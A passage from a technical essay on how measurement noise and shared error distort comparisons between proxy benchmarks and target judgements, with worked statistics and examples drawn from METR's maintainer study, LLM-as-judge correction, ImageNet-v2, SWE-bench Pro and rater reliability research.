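| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Submissions on the same side of both medians | 90% | 70% |
| Overlap between the two top tenths | 78% | 39% |
| Slope of the second measure on the test score | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The overlap falls by half because few submissions are in the top tenth, and a modest error is enough to move one out of it. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for a talk or other special mention, and agreed on only 3. Those choices also depend on how many people a paper might interest, which is probably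 harder to judge. Both committees were measuring the same thing by the same rules, so a proxy that matched half of one committee's acceptances would do as well as a second committee.

Noise in the grades doesn't change the slope of grades on test scores because the slope's formula, like that of the attenuation factor in the diet studies, leaves out the variance of $M$. If the analyst predicts test scores from grades instead, the slope drops from 1 to 0.4. Noise also makes the estimate of the slope of grades on test scores less precise. In this example, its standard error is four times what it would be with error-free grades, so the company would need sixteen times as many submissions to estimate it equally well.

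Only random noise is this harmless. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) simulated a trial of iron supplements that raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Random error in the blood readings left the average estimate at about 6.9. Readings that were also 5 per cent too high in everyone raised it to 7.2, and readings that were 5 per cent too high only in the treated group raised it to 13.3. Engineers who grade one agent's code more generously than another's would likewise cause an error that differs between the groups being compared.

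The slope gives the average difference in fitness between submissions with different test scores but, unlike the correlation, doesn't show how closely fitness follows the scores. To measure that, the analyst needs an estimate of the noise in the grades, which repeated grading can provide.

Noise can also hide real divergence when people use human agreement as the standard. Suppose two of the hurried engineers grade the same code and their errors are unrelated. Their grades correlate at 0.4. A proxy that also correlates at 0.4 with one engineer's grades counts as "as good as a human" by this standard, but its correlation with true fitness is only 0.63.

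Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found both effects in a set of sentence pairs for which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a language model's agreement with the majority was 0.83 for pairs on which all five people agreed and 0.37 for pairs on which at most three did. The model gave nearly the same answers each time it ran, so randomness in its answers doesn't explain the drop, though the disputed pairs may be harder. Its agreement over all pairs, 0.72, looks like human performance next to the 0.70 between individual people, but a majority of five is less noisy than one person, so a sixth person as good as the others should have agreed with the majority more than the model did.

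### Pass-or-fail verdicts

When reviewers only accept or reject, their errors can't average out to zero for each submission. They can only underrate good code and only overrate bad code. Let $\theta$ be the share of submissions that are good, $q$ the chance that a reviewer accepts a good one, and $f$ the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad one. The share accepted is

$$p=q\theta+f(1-\theta)=f+(q-f)\,\theta.$$

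*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The judge's pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above. If a series of models improved from 20 to 80 per cent, the judge's pass rate would rise from 42 to 78 per cent. A proxy that tracked the real improvement perfectly would gain 60 points while the target measure gained 36, so the proxy would appear to diverge from the target. The slope is no longer reliable either, because the judge multiplies every difference in the true rate by $q-f$, which is 0.6 here.

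If the two error rates are known, the analyst can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{q-f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* and stress that error rates estimated on one set of cases must also hold for the cases in the study. They suspect that a lack of good information about those rates is the largest barrier to using the estimator.

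### The METR maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison much like the company's. The proxy was the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in the OpenAI audit described earlier. The target measure was whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, would accept a patch.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They did not know who or what had written each patch. To see how noisy their decisions were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would therefore score 50 per cent.

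Before this adjustment, the automated pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58 per cent of the time and that maintainers accepted their work about 23 per cent of the time, or 33 per cent after adjustment. If 68 per cent is the right number to divide the acceptance rate by, noise in the reviews accounts for nearly a third of the original gap.

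Dividing by 68 per cent is the Rogan–Gladen formula with $f=0$, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10 per cent of bad patches, the model with 34 per cent accepted has

$$\theta=\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.68-0.10}=41\%$$

good patches instead of 50. Nobody knows the real figure, because the study had no set of patches known to be bad. A future study could plant some with deliberate faults.

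The human patches raise a further problem, because they are in the sample only because someone once accepted them. Some may have been lucky. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the chance that a person who tests positive is really ill, which here is the chance that an accepted patch is really good:

$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{qg}{qg+f(1-g)},$$

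where $g$ is the share of good patches among all those that people originally submitted. Suppose $g$ is one half, $f$ is 10 per cent, and the original reviewers had the same error rates as the new ones. A re-acceptance rate of 68 per cent then implies that 88 per cent of the merged patches were good and that maintainers accept 76 per cent of good patches, not 68.

| Assumption | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | True share if 34% are accepted |
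| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers never accept a bad patch | 68% | 0% | 50% |
| They accept some bad patches | 68% | 10% | 41% |
| They accept some, and some merged human patches were bad | 76% | 10% | 37% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic about the human patches. Before a project merges a patch, its author has usually revised it in response to comments, and automated checks have run on it, so the original decision was likely more reliable than a single fresh review.

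Other flaws in the baseline work in the opposite direction. METR notes that maintainers may have recognised patches that were already in their projects. Patches that have been revised may also be more obviously good than a good first attempt by an AI. Either would make 68 per cent too high an estimate of how often maintainers accept good AI patches. If the right rate were 55 per cent, 62 per cent of the model's patches in the example would be good. The human patches are therefore reasonable evidence that the reviews are noisy, but they give an unreliable estimate of how often maintainers reject good AI code.

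The baseline also rests on only 47 patches, so a 95 per cent interval for the re-acceptance rate runs from about 54 to 80 per cent. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points. For noise to explain the whole gap, maintainers would have to accept only about 39 per cent of good patches, which seems unlikely. Any bad patches they accepted would make the real gap larger. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also included failures to fix the bug, as well as matters of style.

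The maintainers also rated how far each patch had got towards something they could merge, and about 85 per cent of the human patches got at least 80 per cent of the way. Counting every patch that got that far as a success still leaves an unadjusted gap of 23.8 points, so disagreement over finishing touches can't fully explain it.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The automated score rose 15.5 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but some of that difference arises because noise in the verdicts shrinks the measured rise in acceptance. After the adjustment, the difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats the trend as suggestive at most. It also doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable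 code, since they had only one attempt and no feedback.

Comparisons between the models need extra care because all five share one baseline. Suppose half of each of two agents' patches are good, but maintainers accept 80 per cent of the first agent's good patches and only 60 per cent of the second's, because its style is unfamiliar. The raw acceptance rates are 40 and 30 per cent. Dividing both by the shared baseline of 68 per cent gives 59 and 44 per cent, which widens a false difference from 10 points to 15. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates can even reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, the quantity $q-f$ for one AI judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the rates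 separately for each model before deciding whether to pool them, which removes much of the saving from sharing them.

### ImageNet-v2

In the maintainer study the noise was in the verdicts, but it can also enter earlier, when researchers choose the cases for the target measure. A well-known example involves ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in image recognition. For years researchers compared models by their accuracy on its test set, and by 2019 people worried that they had tuned their models to those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could account for about one point of that drop.

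They had taken care to make the new images as easy as the old ones. They measured easiness by selection frequency, the fraction of human annotators who say that an image matches its label. They collected candidate images from Flickr, showed each candidate and each image in a sample of the old ones to about ten annotators, and picked candidates so that the two sets had the same distribution of selection frequencies.

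Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in this step. The makers of ImageNet had already discarded images with low selection frequencies, whereas the Flickr candidates included many of them. Now take an old image and a candidate that eight of ten annotators selected. Most candidates have a true frequency below 0.8, so this one more likely got there through lucky readings. The old image comes from a better pool, and its reading is less likely to be too high. Matching the two readings therefore tends to pair an easier old image with a harder new one, even though each reading is unbiased. (Scores that someone picks for being high fall back for the same reason, which matters again under optimisation.)

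A simple model in the paper gives the size of the effect. If $n$ annotators see each image and the true frequencies in the two pools follow certain standard curves, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a fraction $n/(n+s)$ looks like the old test set and the rest looks like unfiltered candidates. The value of $s$ depends on the shape of the curves. With $s=4$, as in the paper's illustration, ten annotators leave 29 per cent of the set effectively unfiltered and forty leave 9 per cent, and no finite number of annotators brings this share to zero.

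The researchers could not have detected this from the original readings, because they had chosen the images to make those readings match. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping only those that land heads every time. The kept coins look rigged, but they would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new readings, with 40 annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 for the new ones, whereas in the original readings the new images had been slightly ahead, by 73 to 71. Both averages rose partly because the second study paid annotators more and screened them. To rule out the change in procedure as the cause of the reversal, the team went back to the original data, matched images with five of the annotators and checked the result with the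 others. The readings used for matching were 2 to 3 points too high. Matching with five annotators instead of ten also increased the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNet-v2 would have been if its images had really been as easy as the old ones:

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original comparison | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new readings | 5.7 points |
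| Reweighting, with a jackknife correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points |

Reweighting by the new readings alone still leaves some bias, because 40 readings are noisy too. The last two rows show alternative ways to handle this. The jackknife estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when one annotator is left out, while the other method models the noise explicitly. The final figure has a margin of 1.5 points either way and assumes the model is roughly right.

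About 8 of the 11.7 points were therefore due to harder images. The models did make more mistakes on ImageNet-v2, but most of the drop was not evidence that they had been tuned to the old test set. The cause of the other 3.6 points is unknown. The analysis did not model differences in how readily annotators accept images. Annotators' standards may also have changed over the years, in which case the old images had passed two different filters and the new ones only one. Any remainder could come from other differences between the images or from tuning to the old test set, which Engstrom and colleagues could not separate.

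The original comparison had also seemed to provide evidence against tuning, because each point of progress on the old test set came with 1.13 points on the new one. The correction reduced this figure to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, which made the evidence much weaker.

### Defects in the proxy

The proxy and target measure can also disagree because the proxy contains faulty items, even if the target measure is sound. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

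An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true number could be higher.

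The defects push scores in both directions. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some descriptions omit requirements or mislead the model, so good code fails. Other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. The engineers found this last defect in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1 per cent. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average score and still distort the ranking of models.

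A model with a high score can still have passed broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. The agents' review judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves 531, so that model must have passed at least 56 of the 200. It might have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the missing requirements or seen the solutions in training.

Whether such defects count as divergence depends on where they come from. If a few bad tasks got into an otherwise sound benchmark, they are part of the error $a$, and repairing them fixes the problem. But OpenAI traces many of the defects to how people build these benchmarks. The tests come from real projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. More tasks drawn the same way would bring in more of the same defects, so these defects are part of $U$ and a real difference between the proxy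 and the target.

Defects of this kind could also have inflated the gap in the maintainer study. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task, but it did not pick those patches at random. OpenAI found 82 seriously flawed tasks in the same benchmark, so there may be more wrongly rejected patches. If a fifth of the failing patches were good, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 16.

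## Replicated target measurements

When expert grades agree only moderately with the tests, the company needs to know how noisy the grades are. To find out, it can have a second engineer grade the same submissions without seeing the first engineer's grades. The second grade is a replicate, meaning another measurement of the same target on the same case, with independent error.

Write the two grades as $M_1=T+b_1$ and $M_2=T+b_2$. Suppose the errors have the same variance and are unrelated to $T$ and to each other. The only thing the grades then have in common is fitness, so their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$, and

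$$\mathrm{corr}(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_M^2}=R_M.$$

If the engineers' grades correlate at 0.5, half of the variance in each set is error. The company can estimate $R_P$ in the same way, by running a second suite of independently chosen tests. If the proxy and the target measure share no error, then $r=\rho\sqrt{R_PR_M}$, and solving for the true agreement gives Spearman's correction:

$$\rho=\frac{r}{\sqrt{R_PR_M}}.$$

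For the company with the sound proxy, this is $0.569/\sqrt{0.8\times0.5}=0.90$, the correct value. Dividing by $\sqrt{R_M}$ alone gives 0.80, which is how well the company's present test suite, noise included, tracks fitness.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 submissions, the standard error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11 even if the signal shares are known exactly, so an estimate can exceed 1 by chance. An estimate well above 1 in a large sample means one of the assumptions is wrong.

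### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Suppose the two engineers trained together and both overrate long comments. Signal accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in their grades, this shared preference for 30 per cent and independent error for 20 per cent. Their grades correlate at 0.8, which an analyst would mistake for $R_M$. The correction then gives $0.569/\sqrt{0.8\times0.8}=0.71$, so a sound proxy still looks mediocre.

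Error that the grades share with the proxy has the opposite effect. In the earlier shared-error case, the true agreement was 0.5. An analyst who knows that $R_M$ is 0.5 and applies the correction gets 0.90 again, which is much further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.569.

Both problems can occur together. If each engineer's errors correlate at 0.8 with the tests' errors and have nothing else in common, the two engineers' errors correlate with each other at $0.8^2=0.64$. The two sets of grades then correlate at 0.82, and the correction gives 0.70. The company would see that the engineers agree closely with each other and equally well with the tests, and would have no sign of a problem.

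### A further measure with separate errors

To detect the shared error, the company needs a target measure whose errors come from a different source than the tests' errors. Suppose the test writers and the original reviewers all worked from one specification, and the company now asks engineers to judge the code against the customers' original requests. Say these new grades also have a signal share of 0.5, and their errors are unrelated to those of the tests and the original reviewers.

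| | Sound-proxy case | Shared-error case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and original grades | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Tests and new grades | 0.569 | 0.316 |
| Original grades and new grades | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman's correction, original grades | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spearman's correction, new grades | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the shared-error case, the correlation with the tests drops from 0.569 to 0.316. The difference, 0.253, is the part of the original correlation that came from shared error. With 100 submissions, the standard error of this difference is about 0.09, so a drop this large would probably be detectable, but a drop of 0.1 could easily be chance.

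The comparison depends on the two target measures having the same signal share. If the new grades were much noisier, with a signal share of only 0.15, their correlation with the tests would drop to about 0.31 even for the sound proxy. The correlation between the two sets of grades helps to detect this, because it would then be 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the correlation with the tests doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence, since the new grades may share as much error with the tests as the old ones did. The company therefore needs a reason, apart from the scores, to think that the new grades go wrong for different reasons.

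### What a replicate has to redraw

So far each grade has had a single error term. But two grades can differ because different engineers gave them, the agent worked on different tasks, an engineer was tired on one occasion, or the agent wrote different code with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in its output). Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, gives each source of variation its own variance. A researcher estimates these variances by varying the sources separately, then works out which of them count as error for a given claim.

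Suppose many agents attempt one task and a single engineer grades all their code. The engineer's general severity doesn't matter here, because it lowers every grade equally. Say the variance of the grades is 100, made up as follows: 10 from lasting differences between agents, 40 from how well this task suits each agent, 20 from the random seed, 10 from the engineer's taste for certain agents' style, and 20 from slips on the day. The correlation between these grades and a second set depends on what the company changes:

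| Second set of grades | Sources redrawn | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same engineer, same code, a month later | Occasion | 0.80 |
| Another engineer, same code | Occasion, judge | 0.70 |
| Another engineer, new attempt at the same task | Occasion, judge, seed | 0.50 |
| Another engineer, attempt at another task | Occasion, judge, seed, task | 0.10 |

If the company wants to know whether these particular submissions are fit to use, the code is fixed, and $R_M$ is 0.70. If it wants to know which agent is better in general, luck with the seed and the task also counts as error, and $R_M$ is only 0.10. The company can't answer either question by having the same engineer grade the code again, or by running a language model twice as the judge, since the model may repeat nearly all its mistakes, as the judge in Im's study did.

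Averaging reduces only the errors that vary among the grades being averaged. If one engineer grades each agent's work on 50 tasks, the signal share of the average is 0.46, and no number of tasks could raise it above 0.50 because the same engineer's taste affects every grade. If five engineers each take ten of the tasks and grade every agent on them, the signal share is 0.74 with the same number of grades.

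The theory doesn't help with a source that nobody varies. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of AI agents that talk to simulated customers. Raters may agree perfectly about the transcripts, but if the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, all the raters are judging the same distorted material. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion in the whole field could be quite different.

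### More replicates or more cases

If $k$ replicates have unrelated errors of equal variance, their average has the same signal variance as one grade but only $1/k$ of the error variance. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the signal share of the average:

$$R_k=\frac{kR_M}{1+(k-1)R_M}.$$

With $R_M=0.5$, two grades give 0.67, four give 0.80 and nine give 0.90. The sound proxy's correlation with the average grade would rise from 0.569 for one grade to 0.66, 0.72 and 0.76, and could never pass 0.80 because of the noise in the tests. For the two engineers who both overrate long comments, the formula is much too optimistic. Putting their correlation of 0.8 into it predicts a signal share of 0.89 for the average of their grades, but the real one is 0.56. (The effective number of judges is lower than the head count for the same reason.)

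Suppose the company can collect at most 400 grades and wants to estimate the true agreement of its sound proxy. The table gives the approximate standard error of the corrected correlation, assuming normal scores and a known $R_P$.

| Submissions | Grades for each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.066 |

Grading 400 submissions once each would also give about 0.054, but only if the company already knew the exact value of $R_M$. With two grades for each of 200 submissions, the company can estimate $R_M$ itself and loses almost no precision. After about two grades per submission, it does better to have the engineers grade new submissions, unless the grades are much noisier than in this example.

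### Replicates as instruments

Economists use replicates in a slightly different way. An instrument for a noisy measurement is another variable that follows the true value but not the noise. In the earlier example of the engineers who graded in a hurry, noise reduced the slope of test scores on grades from 1 to 0.4. A second engineer's grade can serve as an instrument for the first engineer's:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,M_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(M_1,M_2)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,T)}{\sigma_T^2}=1.$$

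The formula does not include the variance of the noise, so the slope is right again. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed techniques of this kind for experiments. Their method of "obviously related instrumental variables" uses each of two measurements as an instrument for the other and combines the results. They applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students, in which the students' choices affected what they earned, and replicated three classic experiments. Allowing for measurement error changed the results substantially. They warn that ignoring it may lead a whole field to identify "new" phenomena, because two noisy measures of one thing can look like measures of two different things. The same mistake can make a proxy appear to diverge from its target when it does not.

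One of their results concerns two attitudes to gambling. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of bets with unknown odds, such as a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown contents. Compound risk aversion is a dislike of bets that involve several random steps, even when the overall odds match those of a simple bet. After correction for measurement error, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.86, so they appear to be nearly the same.

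Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tested this by teaching one group to work out the overall odds of a compound bet and a control group the basics of a foreign language. In the control group, aversion to one kind of compound bet correlated at 0.64 with aversion to ambiguous urns. Two measurements of the same attitude correlated at 0.675 for the compound bets and 0.771 for the urns, so Spearman's correction gives about 0.89. In the group taught to work out the odds, compound risk aversion almost disappeared, ambiguity aversion stayed about as strong as before, and the correlation between them was low and no longer significant. Wu and colleagues concluded that people who can't work out the odds of a compound bet probably treat it as ambiguous. Even a high corrected correlation therefore describes only the conditions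 in which it was measured. Training an AI system might similarly weaken the correlation between a proxy and its target by changing only one of them.

Correction can also help outside student samples. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied the method of Gillen and colleagues to data from 4,282 people in the Netherlands and found that it improved the correlations between measures.

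An instrument fails in the same way as Spearman's correction if the replicates share a bias. If a shared taste raised the correlation between the hurried engineers' grades from 0.4 to 0.7, the estimated slope would be $0.4/0.7=0.57$ instead of 1. For such cases, *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models* (Li, 2025) derives bounds on the slope from assumptions about how far the measurement can consistently depart from the true value.

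### The dispute over 0.52

Personnel psychologists have argued for decades over what agreement between two raters means. To validate a hiring test, they correlate applicants' or employees' scores with the job performance ratings their supervisors give them. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) reviewed earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.52 on average. A researcher who takes 0.52 as $R_M$ divides each test's correlation with the ratings by $\sqrt{0.52}=0.72$, which raises it by 39 per cent. For tests of general mental ability, this raises the correlation from 0.37 to 0.51.

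LeBreton, Scherer and James objected in 2014 that 0.52 seemed too low, which would make the corrected correlations too high. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, replied that other estimates ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 and that they knew of no evidence that directly contradicted 0.52. They added that the choice of estimate doesn't affect which test an employer should use, because the correction multiplies every correlation by the same number. That is true for an employer choosing among tests, but the choice does affect estimates of how far a particular test falls short.

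A deeper objection is that two supervisors may each be right about a different part of the job. One may see how an employee treats customers while the other sees the accounts. If so, their disagreement is not all error, and the correlation of 0.52 between their ratings understates how much of each rating reflects real performance. Shen and colleagues answered that an organisation should want to predict what its possible supervisors have in common, because it hires people to work for the organisation and not for one supervisor. In generalizability theory's terms, they define the target so that each supervisor's own view counts as error. This target is reasonable, but the correlation between ratings can't show that it is the right one.

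Supervisors might also agree partly because they make the same mistake, such as overrating employees who speak well. Shen and colleagues write that measurement error is random and so cannot correlate with the predictor. If a hiring test also rewards speaking well, that assumption is false, and the corrected correlation will be too high, as in the shared-error case.

Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, combined 132 samples, using a method that keeps a few large studies from dominating, and found an average interrater reliability of 0.65. With this newer estimate, the corrected correlation for general mental ability is 0.46 instead of 0.51. Average reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and the researchers advise against using one overall figure.

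That difference also weakens the argument that correction never changes the ranking of tests. Suppose one test correlates at 0.30 with ratings of managers and another at 0.32 with ratings of other employees. After correction with the separate figures, the test for managers ranks slightly higher, at 0.40 to 0.39. The company with the coding agent would do best to measure $R_M$ on its own submissions, as METR tried to do with its human patches, instead of using a figure from someone else's reviewers.

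### Raters who confer

A company whose engineers disagree on grades may want them to discuss their scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used discussion in grading the quality of AI safety research proposals, a target that is very hard to measure. A language model wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts, 135 in total. Ten researchers took part, with four assigned to each prompt. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

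Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the pair who had not been in that researcher's discussion. Before discussion, agreement was 53 per cent, little better than chance. After discussion, it was 68 per cent for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

Discussion alone did not produce this rise, since agreement across all levels of confidence fell from 53 per cent before discussion to 49 per cent after. Agreement rose only among the strong-confidence preferences, from 59 to 68 per cent, and fell among the others. Discussion may therefore have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence more than it improved the opinions. The evidence for either effect is thin. Each stage had only about 60 to 70 strong-confidence comparisons, so the nine-point rise has a standard error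 of at least 8 points. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57 per cent agreement, which suggests that discussion did more than supply a second opinion, but that figure rests on only 44 comparisons.

Raters who discuss their scores no longer provide independent measurements, even if the discussion makes the scores more accurate. Suppose two raters' individual scores have a signal share of 0.4 and unrelated errors, and the raters talk until both adopt the average of their scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the signal share rises to 0.57, but the two raters' scores now correlate at 1. An analyst who used that correlation as $R_M$ would conclude that the scores contain no error and would not correct for any. If one rater had instead persuaded the other to adopt their score, the correlation would also be 1, but the signal share would still be 0.4.

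Baig and colleagues avoided this by checking each researcher against the other pair. If two pairs never confer with each other, their scores can still serve as replicates, though of judgement after discussion rather than one person's unaided judgement. The company could do the same by keeping each engineer's original grade, letting the engineers confer in small groups, and estimating $R_M$ from the agreement between groups.

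Even separate groups can make the same mistake if both think of the same persuasive but wrong argument. Some disagreement also reflects real differences rather than noise. Baig and colleagues had a language model classify 129 disagreements from the discussions. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which people can resolve by talking. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 per cent from different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty. Researchers who weigh these differently may, like the two supervisors, be measuring different targets.

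For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these labels 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Noise in the labels accounts for some of that shortfall from 100 per cent, and the replicates can be used to limit how much. Suppose errors are unrelated and equally likely in either direction. If the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate, both must be right about 87 per cent of the time, since $0.87^2+0.13^2\approx0.77$. A perfect judge would then score 87 per cent, and the model's score of 60 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64 per cent. If the labels are more accurate than the other researchers, as the filter for confidence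 should ensure, the correction is smaller. Label noise therefore explains little of the model's low score, although with only 92 pairs the score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The calculation can't detect opinions that all the researchers share. All ten came from two organisations in the same field, and two of the researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. Finding out whether the labels reflect good research or only what this community likes would require a measure with a different source of error, such as the results of the projects after other people had carried them out.

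## Prespecified held-out task families

A new set of judges doesn't help much if all the tasks come from the same few sources. Suppose the company has 500 coding tasks, 100 from each of five code repositories. It shuffles them, uses 250 for the proxy and has its engineers grade the agents' work on the other 250. Although no task is in both halves, both contain tasks from every repository, so an agent that suits one repository, perhaps because it knows the project's conventions, scores higher on both. The same goes for a task format, such as bug reports that quote an error message, and for a solution method, such as searching the code for the quoted message.

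Tasks with a common source, format or solution method form a task family, and their results tend to be correlated. Splitting tasks at random tests only whether the proxy's results extend to new tasks from the same families. If the claim is about the company's work in general, the company has to hold out whole families, using some repositories for the proxy and different ones for the engineers' grades.

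### The precision of a score from a few families

Write an agent's score on task $j$ of family $i$ as

$$X_{ij}=\mu+g_i+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's average over all the families it might meet, $g_i$ is how much better or worse it does in family $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is particular to the task. Let the standard deviations of $g$ and $e$ be $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and assume that all these terms are unrelated. The average of $n$ tasks from one family then has an error variance of $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$, and averaging $F$ such families divides this by $F$:

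$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\tau^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Fn}.$$

More tasks per family reduce only the second term. Take $\tau=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.4$, which is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result when the agent passes 80 per cent of the time. With 500 tasks in total:

| Families | Tasks in each | Variance from families | Variance from tasks | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
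| 5 | 100 | 0.00200 | 0.00032 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.00050 | 0.00032 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.00010 | 0.00032 | 0.020 |

An analyst who treats the 500 tasks as unrelated will report a standard error of 0.018 in every row. With five families, the correct standard error is 2.6 times as large, and the 500 tasks give only as much precision as 73 unrelated ones. A million tasks from the same five repositories would still leave a standard error of 0.045.

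Having few families also makes the standard error hard to estimate. With five family averages, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, which is about 13 points. With twenty families, it extends 6 points either way. Setting up a new family costs more than adding a task to an old one. If a family costs $C_F$ to set up and each task costs $C_t$, the cheapest design for a given precision has $n=(\sigma/\tau)\sqrt{C_F/C_t}$ tasks in each family. A family that costs as much to set up as 25 tasks should therefore have about 20 tasks.

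The same model gives the error shared between the two halves of a random split. Suppose each half has 50 tasks from each of the five repositories, and each agent has its own strengths and weaknesses across repositories. The error variance of an agent's score in each half is $0.002+0.16/250=0.00264$, where the 0.002 comes from family effects that are the same in both halves. The errors therefore correlate at 0.76, even though the halves share no tasks. If each half used different, unrelated repositories, $c$ would be zero.

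Checking that an agent does well in every family takes far more tasks than estimating its average over families. Estimating its score in one family to within 5 points takes about 250 tasks, so doing it for twenty families takes about 5,000. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that evaluators can't do much better without some known connection between the families. In their construction, the model's failure rate in each family is slightly above or slightly below one half, independently of the others, so testing in one family gives no evidence about another. Fewer tests are enough when the families overlap and one set of cases, suitably weighted, can represent them all. Even then, they assume that the evaluator knows which families matter, which a company that keeps taking on new customers doesn't know.

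### What to fix in advance

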